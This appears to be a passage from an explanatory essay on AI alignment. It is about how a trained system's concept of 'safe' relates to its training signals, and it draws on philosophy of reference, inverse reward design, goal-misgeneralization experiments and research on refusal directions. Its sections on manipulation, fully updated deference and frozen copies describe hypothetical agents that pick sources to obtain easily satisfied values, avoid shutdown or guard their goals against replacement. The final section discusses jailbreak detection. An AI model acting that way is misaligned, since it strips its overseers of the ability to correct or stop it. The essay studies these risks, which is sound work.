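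Sinhababu also imagines a future in which racism, sexism and class prejudice turn out to have been the strongest influences on moral words throughout history. The causal theory would then imply that racism is right. Sinhababu thinks this case also counts against Ruth Millikan's theory, which Dowell favours, and against Schroeter and Schroeter's view that reference belongs to a whole tradition of use.

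Sinhababu argues that anyone who thinks intuition is correct about Putnam's case should trust it here too. Tobia and colleagues found that intuition about Putnam's case is divided, which weakens this argument. And "right" could still refer to a single property for some other reason, even if Boyd is wrong about what makes it refer.

The argument from a bad history is harder to answer, and it also applies to "safe". Suppose historians found that inspectors' use of the word had always depended mainly on which accidents cost factory owners money. Nobody would then call a room safe if its fumes killed only labourers whose families never sued. A trained system could have this problem on a smaller scale. If its labellers had mostly marked as unsafe whatever drew complaints, then on a causal theory the system's concept of "unsafe" might refer to what draws complaints. In that case, the system would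 be *correct* to approve a harmful answer that nobody complained about.

### Reference magnetism

Another way to find one property behind a messy pattern of use is to ask which properties are easier to refer to. The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that use alone never determines what a word means. Everything people have said so far with "green" fits the property of being green, but it also fits being green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Lewis thought that some properties are more *natural* than others because they mark real similarities between things. In his view, a word refers to the property with the best combination of naturalness and fit with people's use. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*, since natural properties seem to attract words.

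According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* (2024), natural categories such as "dog" and "hurricane" support predictions and explanations, while "round and green things" and "things to take from one's home during a fire" support them far less well or not at all. A preference for natural properties would also rule out the absurd patchworks that fit the inspector's labels.

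Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2016. If one highly natural moral property fits both planets' use of "right" closely enough, the word refers to that property on both planets, and at least one planet has made moral mistakes. This would also explain why the astronaut can't settle a moral question by learning which planet the spaceship came from. But the account works only if such a property exists and is much more natural than its rivals.

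A magnet might attract the word "safe" to the wrong property. The most natural property that separates the inspector's 500 safe rooms from the rest is probably the absence of one chemical, which is too narrow. Harm to living tissue is a more promising candidate, because biologists can study it and it supports predictions. But no natural property distinguishes a yearly risk of one in 10,000 from one in 11,000, and it isn't obvious that a property that counts harm to the neighbours is more natural than one that doesn't. Lewis's theory is also about what a word means, so even where a magnet exists, a network trained on the labels could still learn to detect haze.

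### Natural abstractions

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post written against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, summarises the hypothesis as the view that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. If most human concepts are of this kind, an AI will probably have them too, and ontology mismatch will be less of a problem.

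The standard example is a gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows, as Wentworth explains in *The Plan*, a yearly research update. An observer can soon predict almost nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends almost entirely on the gas.

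Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the hypothesis exact. Take two things that an agent can observe, X₁ and X₂, such as the molecules in two well-separated parts of the box, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

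The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. So does the bias of a die, if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the next 500. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and once you know the bias, one batch doesn't help you predict the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, each of which mediates between the two. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's contains only shared information. No weaker condition would guarantee the result, because Bob could have used X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each.

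The theorem allows for some error. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match. Given the second batch, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average about the first result, and the theorem guarantees that, given the coin's bias, at most about 0.12 bits remain.

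We can apply the same test to "safe". In a well-mixed room, the concentration of a toxic gas is nearly a natural latent between air samples from opposite ends. Suppose "safe" means a concentration below 10 parts per million. You can tell from either sample whether the room is safe, unless the concentration is close to 10, so redundancy roughly holds. But mediation fails, because if you know only that the room is safe, a reading of 9 at one end still makes a reading of about 9 at the other end much more likely.

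An AI that modelled the concentration could work out whether it was below 10 parts per million, or below 5 or 20, but nothing about the air determines which of these limits counts as safe. Biology would set the limit if people always fell ill above 10 parts per million and never below it, but when the risk rises smoothly with the dose, someone has to choose one.

### Gases, dogs and goodness

It is unclear how far the mathematics extends beyond examples like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher sympathetic to the work, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss anything as abstract as friendship, loyalty or goodness, although such concepts are central to much of the debate about alignment. The paper also argues that the mathematics is too loosely linked to the everyday examples, and proposes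 a standard set of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

In reply to that post, one reader doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that a person can sit on them. Another points out that the definitions of words such as "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement of good or bad. "Safe" seems to have both features. It groups very different things by what they do to people, and calling something safe partly means that its risks are acceptable.

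What counts as natural also depends on what the learner has observed. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a follow-up by the same researcher, notes that language models have learned mostly from text written by people, with little direct observation of the physical world. A model might therefore learn a summary of how people write about safety. If people write about it in several incompatible ways, that summary is less likely to correspond to a single property.

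Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how far an AI would share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gives a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. If the hypothesis fails badly, Wentworth expects an AI that cares about "humans" to care about its own alien version of the concept. It might then replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources.

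Yudkowsky replied that an AI may well have a concept of electrons, because that concept helps to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap with human concepts about possible actions, and much less with *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no category for "easy to understand", or might have seven categories for how various things respond to various methods. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, and adds that his larger disagreement with Wentworth is probably about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal at all. Wentworth answered that they hardly disagree on this, since neither expects it to.

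A year and a half later, Wentworth returned to the example and partly agreed. An AI might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but it wouldn't use the concept in its own thinking the way we do. The same could be true of "safe". A system that predicts people well would need some idea of what they find harmful, including dulled judgement, even if no gas could harm the system itself. But using this idea to predict people doesn't give the system a reason to act on it.

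Evidence from inside networks bears on this only indirectly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses preliminary audits by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which suggest that about 90% of the neuron poles in one open language model have one main job. That is encouraging for finding recognisable concepts in a network, but a recognisable concept can still cover the wrong cases. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a researcher who was first author on a paper about finding features in GPT-4 describes a neuron in an older model that seemed to respond to the word "stop". Most instances of "stop" didn't activate it, and it turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop".

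### Newton's "mass" and partial reference

Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that a sentence can be true even if one of its words has no single referent. His example was Isaac Newton's word "mass", which could refer to either of two quantities in Einstein's physics. *Rest mass* stays the same however fast a body moves. *Relativistic mass* is the rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% greater than the rest mass. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have distinguished them by measurement.

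Field thought it arbitrary to say that Newton's "mass" meant relativistic mass and not rest mass, or the reverse. He proposed that the word *partially denoted* both. On his account, a statement containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

| Statement | Relativistic mass | Rest mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parked lorry has more mass than a parked bicycle | true | true | true |
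| Momentum is mass times velocity | true | false | neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | false | true | neither |
| The previous two statements together | false | false | false |

"Safe" may work in the same way. Before the new gas leaked, the trainers could have said that a room is safe if it injures no one, and that nobody leaves a safe room worse off. Both statements were true of every room they had seen. The new gas injures no one but leaves people worse off through lasting effects on the mind, so the statements can't both be true. The second is false if "safe" means only that nobody is injured, and the first is false if it also excludes lasting effects on the mind. Neither the trainers' past use of the word nor the chemistry of the gas determines which statement to give up. "This room is safe" would then be neither true nor false of the room with the new gas, although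 it would still be plainly false of a room full of poison.

Elliott and Isserow allow for something similar in ethics. They point out that everyday physics doesn't distinguish weight from mass, and that everyday morality might likewise treat two properties as one. Physicists could keep both of Field's quantities and use whichever suited the problem, but the plant's managers have only one door and must either open it or keep it shut.

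### What investigators can find out and what someone must decide

Much of "safe" behaves like "water". The inspector, the trainers and the agent can all be wrong about what a gas does to lungs and brains, how long the effects last and how likely they are at a given dose. The officials who once accepted high levels of lead were mistaken about what those levels did to children. An agent's concept can point to facts like these, and better evidence can correct the agent's verdicts.

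Some questions that seem to call for a decision may turn out to be factual. If the workers with duller judgement drive cranes, investigators might find that the gas does injure people, through accidents, which would make the room unsafe even by the narrow standard. People may also discover, when they think about why they object to injuries, that their reasons already cover a slight loss of judgement.

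But evidence about the gas won't determine how much risk is acceptable, or probably whether the neighbours' interests count as much as the workers'. Even if these questions have correct answers, as a moral realist could insist, neither the causal history of "safe" nor the naturalness of the candidate properties seems able to supply them, so in practice someone has to choose. When officials set a limit on lead in the blood, for example, they rely on researchers to discover the effects of each dose, but they decide themselves which effects to tolerate.

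Once people have made such a decision, "safe" can again name a single property, as "water" does. If they count lasting effects on the mind as harm and set the acceptable risk at one in a million, whether a particular room meets that standard is a matter of fact, and everyone might be wrong about it. Until they decide, an agent that approves the room with the new gas is choosing the standard for them.

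## How pointers and frozen copies act in novel situations

Suppose someone who can't tell elms from beeches goes to a nursery for an elm, picks an unlabeled tree and plants it. The tree turns out to be a beech. The choice was a mistake because the word "elm" on their shopping list refers to elms, but that didn't help them pick the right tree.

The gardener could have avoided the mistake by realizing that this might be the wrong tree and asking someone. Similarly, a pointer changes what a trained system does only if the system notices that a case is new and can get evidence about what its concept refers to, for example from a person or a gas meter.

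### Goals as hypotheses

A system has a reason to consult people if it treats its training signals as evidence about the target and not as the definition of it. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics was an early design along these lines. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, distinguishes three things that an AI might be trying to achieve. For an agent that inspects rooms, they would be:

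- whatever it has stored under the label "safe";
- the stored description itself, such as "no yellow haze";
- a property of the world that the stored description approximates.

An agent that pursues whatever description it has stored under "safe" can succeed by replacing that description with one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that pursues its current description has no reason to replace it, but will resist corrections because it treats the description as correct by definition. An agent that pursues the property the description is meant to capture can accept corrections, because the programmers may know more about that property than it does.

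Yudkowsky calculates how much weight an AI should give a programmer's remark. Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being "friendly", meaning good for people. Programmers approve 80% of friendly plans and object to one in 10,000. They object to 90% of unfriendly plans and approve 1%. Otherwise they say nothing. By Bayes' theorem, an objection raises the chance that the plan is unfriendly from 10% to 99.9%, and approval raises the chance that it is friendly to 99.86%. If the programmers are paying attention, silence raises the chance that it is friendly to about 95%, because they are more likely to speak up about bad plans.

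The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to stay in contact with its programmers, even without a separate goal of obeying them. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky puts the chance that the plan is friendly at 81%. The doubt about the description usually lowers the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect which one the AI chooses. But it counts against an action that would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would lose its best chance of correcting the description.

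Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If certain events simply raise or lower the number attached to a goal, the AI may pursue those events. The number has to be an estimate of something the events are evidence about.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalized this idea. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and should drive on dirt rather than grass. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the function assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

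Their robot treats Alice's function as an observation about what she wanted, made with particular surroundings in mind. The reward for a route is wᵀφ, where φ counts the route's features, such as squares of dirt and grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Alice wrote the weights w̃ for a training world M̃, but her true preferences may correspond to other weights, w. The robot estimates them with

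P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior probability for w. φ̃ is the average feature count the robot gets in the training world by following Alice's weights, so wᵀφ̃ measures how good that behaviour is if w is what she actually wants. A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing reward functions.

The normalising term, Z̃(w), adds up exp(β wᵀφ̃) over all the reward functions Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Without it, the robot would favour, for example, weights that give an enormous bonus to every possible route. Alice's function leads to a high score under those weights, but so would any other function, so her choice is no evidence for them. Dividing by Z̃(w) removes their advantage. Calculating the term takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each function Alice might have written,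 so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

The training world contains no lava, so the lava count in every φ̃ is zero. The weight on lava therefore affects neither wᵀφ̃ nor Z̃(w), and the robot learns nothing about it from what Alice wrote. Alice also need not have been able to express the right weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the true reward can come from a different set of functions than the one the designer chose from.

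This uncertainty doesn't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, its average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample several candidate weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

In small grid worlds, this kept the robot off the lava much more reliably than taking Alice's function literally. One test closely resembles the case of the gas and the haze. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test some lava squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

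All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it "target", so the robot could be careful about what Alice meant and still drive into lava. A pointer can fail this way if it gets its information through a frozen copy.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask their designers further questions.

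### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent in the chemical plant knows that a room contains a colourless toxic gas. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to "safe" meaning "no haze" and 0.1 to "safe" meaning "harmless air". Approving the room is worth +1 if "no haze" is right and −100 if "harmless air" is right. Rejecting it is worth 0. Asking the inspector reduces the payoff by 0.5 and reveals which meaning is right.

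| Action | If "safe" means no haze | If "safe" means harmless air | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The agent should ask, even though it is 90% confident in a meaning that permits approving the room. An agent with a frozen copy of "no haze" approves at once. By its standard, approval is certainly worth +1, and asking would lose 0.5.

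The agent's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to "harmless air". Approving is worth 1 − 101p and asking is worth 0.5 − p, so the agent approves the room if p is below 0.5%, asks if p is between 0.5% and 50%, and rejects the room if p is higher. An agent with p at 0.4% approves the poisonous room even though it has a pointer. The training labels can't change p, so p has to come from the agent's built-in preferences or from something else it has learned.

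The agent also has to suspect that the gas is there. Suppose it can't detect the gas, but the inspector can check the room and decide whether to approve it. With p at 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the room has more than a 5% chance of containing gas. If it believes that one in 100 rooms that look clear contains gas, it will approve them all without asking.

### Noticing that something is new

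Experiments with a simple computer game suggest that the hardest part of handling a novel situation can be noticing that a training correlate no longer matches the intended property. In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent tends to run past it to the right-hand wall.

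Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent hand individual moves to an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. In 1,000 test runs with the coin moved, this helped even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure, and asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked only about as well as asking at random.

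To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One helper received the game screen, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the game. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, apparently in response to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't represent the coin at all, because running right had always been enough.

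Such an agent never weighs whether to ask, because it can't be unsure whether its goal is the coin or the wall if nothing in it represents the coin. This result comes from one game and one training method, though, and systems that learn more about their surroundings may do better.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor about unfamiliar situations can perform nearly as well as the mentor while gradually needing less help, even if some errors are irreparable. The agent judges how familiar a situation is by its distance from those it has already met, so the result depends on how the agent measures distance. If it compares only camera images, a room with invisible toxic gas is at distance zero from the same room without it, and an agent that has already seen the safe room won't ask for help in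 the toxic one.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

A system that does notice something new must decide how its old concept applies. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for the way a concept breaks up when its usual features no longer occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other signs of death soon followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. People changed the definition to brain death, but a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

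*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think AI systems will need to do this constantly, because nearly all human concepts, apart from mathematical ones, refer to bundles of features that happen to occur together. A system's own actions can also separate these features. For example, sensor readings may accurately reflect carbon dioxide levels in the air until an AI rewarded for low readings learns to interfere with the sensors.

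In the plant, the agent would first detect that gas and haze no longer always occur together. It would then list the concepts that fit its training, such as the four functions of gas and haze described earlier. A cautious agent would approve a room only if it is safe under every candidate concept, so it would reject rooms with harmless yellow dye as well as rooms with colourless gas.

Alternatively, the agent can ask whether a room with colourless gas is safe and whether a room with harmless haze is. The two answers are enough to choose among the four candidates. But the agent can't work through every pattern that fits its training. With ten yes/no features, at least 512 kinds of room never appeared in training, and each would take a separate question to settle. The agent therefore has to list only the plausible extensions, and caution won't help if the right one is missing. For example,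 none of the four candidates would rule out a room with a second toxic gas.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried this approach on the same game. They trained an agent with the coin at the far right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in other places, without any rewards. Their algorithm compared the new levels with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture of success under each goal and chose the coin. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

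| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Keeps moving right, with random jumps and drops | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right often hits the coin by accident, so the gains over that baseline are more informative. They were about 4 percentage points for ordinary training, 10 for the average and 16 for a single human choice. Armstrong and colleagues also saw the agent turn back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. But the algorithm is proprietary, and the game suits the method unusually well, because two candidates were enough and one of them was right.

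An old concept may also have more than one legitimate successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses temperature as an example. The idea that "it feels hot today" led both to the physicist's concept, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how people experience heat. Asking people which one they originally meant may not help, because they had never distinguished the two.

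### Manipulation and drift

A system that consults people depends on their answers, which creates an opening for manipulation, possibly by the system itself. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning its values from its inputs is selecting the values it will have. If it can influence those inputs, it may be able to choose values that are easy to satisfy.

Suppose the agent must inspect 100 clear rooms and knows that 40 contain the colourless gas. It thinks "no haze" and "harmless air" are equally likely answers to its question. It can approve all 100 rooms and score 100 if the answer is "no haze", but can approve only 60 and score 60 if the answer is "harmless air". An honest question is therefore worth 80 on average. Now suppose the agent could instead ask a trainee who has never heard of the gas and will certainly answer "no haze".

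Both agents learn from people, but they choose whom to ask differently. An agent that scores its plans by whatever values it will hold afterwards prefers the trainee, because it expects 100 instead of 80. An agent that scores them by its present uncertainty about what "safe" already means does not, because the trainee would give the same answer whichever meaning was right, so the answer is no evidence. Only this second agent has a reason to ask a question whose answer depends on the right meaning. If it approved all 100 rooms after hearing from the trainee, it would expect 100 if "safe" means "no haze" but 60 − 4,000 = −3,940 if it means "harmless air", an average of −1,920.

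Someone who poses as a toxicologist might persuade a system that defers to people that a poisonous gas is harmless. The system can trust some people more than others, but its reasons for trusting them may come from those same people. Yudkowsky notes that untrustworthy programmers would also tell an AI that they were trustworthy. Their assurances therefore can't remove any independent reason the AI has to doubt them.

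Even honest sources can change how they use a word. Suppose the plant's managers gradually start calling a room "safe" when their insurance covers it. An agent whose rule is "whatever these people call safe" would follow them, while an agent with a rule more like Recanati's deferential operator would keep the meaning people had in mind when it learned the word. But the second agent has to distinguish a change of meaning from a correction, and it may hear "We no longer call that safe" in both cases. When officials lowered the limit for lead in children's blood, they were learning more about harm, and a system that dismissed the new limit as a change of meaning would have kept their old mistake.

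### Fully updated deference

Asking people is useful only as long as they know something the system doesn't. Some researchers have hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would make an AI willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The objection to this hope is called *the problem of fully updated deference*.

Suppose the agent believes that "safe" has one of two meanings, each with a probability of 50%, and that the plant's managers know which is right. If it guesses and starts work, it scores +10 or −10, for an average of 0. If it lets the managers switch it off and inspect the rooms themselves, the result is worth 6, because they know the right meaning but work more slowly, so deferring is better than guessing. But the agent could also avoid being switched off, watch the managers for a week to learn which meaning is right, and then do the work itself. If the week of watching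 reduces its score by 1, this is worth 9. Once the agent has learned all it can from the managers, it values its own work at 10 and theirs at 6, and its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer.

This would be fine if the agent had learned the right meaning, but the two meanings it considered may both be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that its makers have programmed to serve their preferences, but which plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so no answer about colours will make it reconsider the paperclips.

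Defenders of the approach can reply that this problem comes from starting with the wrong list of possible meanings. If the true meaning is on the list and has some probability, enough evidence should lead the agent to it, and an agent that then refuses to be switched off may be right that its work is better for people. But an off switch is valuable largely because the designers may have got the list wrong, and an AI that keeps the switch available only when the list is right doesn't protect people from that error.

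Designers can't solve this by having the agent believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right meaning, because it would then have no reason to defer to them. In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, the agent should instead accept that its whole formula for learning from its programmers might be wrong, and not treat this as just one more uncertainty to include in its calculations. The programmers must be able to correct what it does even after it has drawn every conclusion the formula allows. Nobody has a generally accepted way to build this in.

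The problem may not arise soon, because a system has a reason to keep asking people as long as it still has a lot to learn from them. Researchers may also improve their models of human preferences in the meantime. Uncertainty is therefore more useful as a temporary safeguard than as a permanent one.

### People's judgement now, at activation or after reflection

A system that defers to people also needs a rule for *when* their judgement counts. Suppose someone had switched on a system in 1965 to protect children from lead. The official level for concern was then 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood, and it was later lowered to 10. What should the system do about a child with 30?

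If the system defers to people's current judgement, it raises no alarm until officials lower the limit below 30. It then adopts the new limit, whether the officials' reasons were good or bad. It has no incentive to alter what people will think tomorrow, because it evaluates its plans by what they think today. But it may later undo its own work, since its goals are only as consistent over time as people's are.

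If the system defers to people's judgement at activation, its goals are stable, and it can't make them easier to achieve by changing people's opinions later. If it adopts the 1965 limit of 60, it will never treat the child's case as a concern, but if it adopts the officials' reason for having a limit, which was to prevent harm, it can respond as soon as the evidence changes, perhaps before the officials do. It may still resist if people later come to care about something new. It might even stop them from switching it off, unless people in 1965 also wanted their successors to have that power.

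If the system defers to what people would think after reflection, it could warn about the child as soon as it predicts that well-informed officials would. It would also avoid following people into mistakes they would later regret. But nobody can ask the officials what they would think after reflection, so the system has to predict it, and people may have no way to check the prediction. Their conclusions may also depend on which arguments the officials hear and in what order, and someone has to decide what counts as reflecting well.

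Following people's current judgement therefore leaves them the most control, while following the judgement they would reach after reflection would probably be the most accurate if the system's predictions are good. While nobody can check those predictions, it seems better to give up some accuracy to keep that control.

### What a frozen copy does better

A frozen copy avoids several of these problems because its standard never changes. It won't shift as people use a word differently, or learn to prefer a trainee's answers. Similarly, people can fool a smoke alarm by covering its sensor, but no argument will change what it detects. Classifiers that read a written policy each time they judge a case have less of this protection, since anyone who can edit the policy can change the standard they apply.

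Engineers can also test a frozen copy before they rely on it. If a fixed function makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen rooms, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1% for rooms of the same kind. If an agent keeps learning, a test covers only the agent as it was when tested. To rely on its later judgments, the engineers would have to test how it revises its concept, which means anticipating what people might tell it.

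The test of the frozen copy is equally limited in another way, since it gives no information about rooms where gas and haze have separated. A frozen copy is thus a good choice when conditions stay the same, or when manipulation is a bigger danger than novelty. The choice also depends on what the copy controls. Engineers can easily replace a detector that only sounds an alarm, but an agent that has "no yellow haze" as its goal, and is capable enough to protect that goal, may try to stop them from replacing it. Yudkowsky called such an AI "too stable".

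Pointers and frozen copies can work together, with a fixed rule deciding when a system must hand control to someone else. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that yields to a mentor the first time a catastrophic event occurs, if a simple rule can describe the event. The mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. The agent can give up control without a correct theory of what people want, so this part of the design doesn't depend on how much it has left to learn from them. But the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and the safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a bad situation. The designers must also have described the right event in advance, since a leak of colourless gas won't trigger a rule that mentions only haze.

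## Experiments in which the target and its correlates come apart

A thought experiment can stipulate whether an agent's concept of "safe" is about gas or haze, but researchers have to test what a trained network has learned. They train it while a target and a correlate occur together, then separate the two and see which one it follows.

A model's behaviour once the target and its correlates are separated is evidence about the content of its concept, but not proof. For example, one CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. If that run were 50 times as likely under the goal "reach the right-hand end" as under "get the coin", equal prior odds would become 50:1 for the right-hand end. But the run doesn't favour "reach the right-hand end" over "reach the last wall", because either goal would produce it. It also doesn't rule out that the agent has a pointer to the coin but mistakenly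 estimates that coins are always at the end.

### Coins, cheese and yellow lines

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the original CoinRun experiment. The reward was correct, since the agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

In further tests, the agent's behavior fitted "move right" better than "go to the wall". However, the two parts of its network had learned different correlates. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, which predicted future rewards, had tied reward to a location. So there may be no single answer to what the agent's goal was, even for a network this simple.

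Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random levels helped further. This remedy requires little change to the training data, but the trainers have to know which correlation to break. Trinh et al. and Armstrong et al. later tried methods on the same game that don't require this knowledge.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A learner that chose its concept by counting corrections, as in the 141-bit calculation, would probably have stopped relying on the corner sooner.

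In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was tested with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This was a mistake only if the trainers meant the shape and not the colour, and the training rewards were consistent with either. The case is a small instance of the qua problem, because the sample was both a line and a yellow thing. Something in the network or the training method biased the agent towards yellow.

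A correlate can also be a means to the target. In one game, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

### Labels from a weaker model

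When a labeller makes mistakes, the correct answer differs from the one the labeller gives. In a 2023 study of *weak-to-strong generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, whose answers were often wrong. GPT-4 consistently scored better than the weaker model, which it could not have done if it had learned to give whatever answer that model would give. With an extra training term that favoured confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though this was still well below what it could do.

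This supports Christiano's hope that labels might only need to select a concept the system already has. But GPT-4 may have avoided the mistakes because it couldn't predict them. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that models learn from human text, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to imitate. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes applies to that worse case.

### Harm and refusal in chat models

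Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal correlates with harm. An internal state that seems to represent harm might therefore only prepare the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harm and refusal separately, tested this by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, which reversed the usual pairing of harmful requests with words of refusal and harmless ones with words of agreement.

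To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity at the end of harmless requests from its average at the end of harmful ones. They found the refusal direction at a position after the markers that close the user's turn. When they pushed the model along the harmfulness direction, its answers to harmless requests shifted from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement about harm even when that judgement doesn't lead to a refusal.

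Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

The researchers used that measure to build a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second.

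| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreaks that use a prompt template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful requests that the model accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

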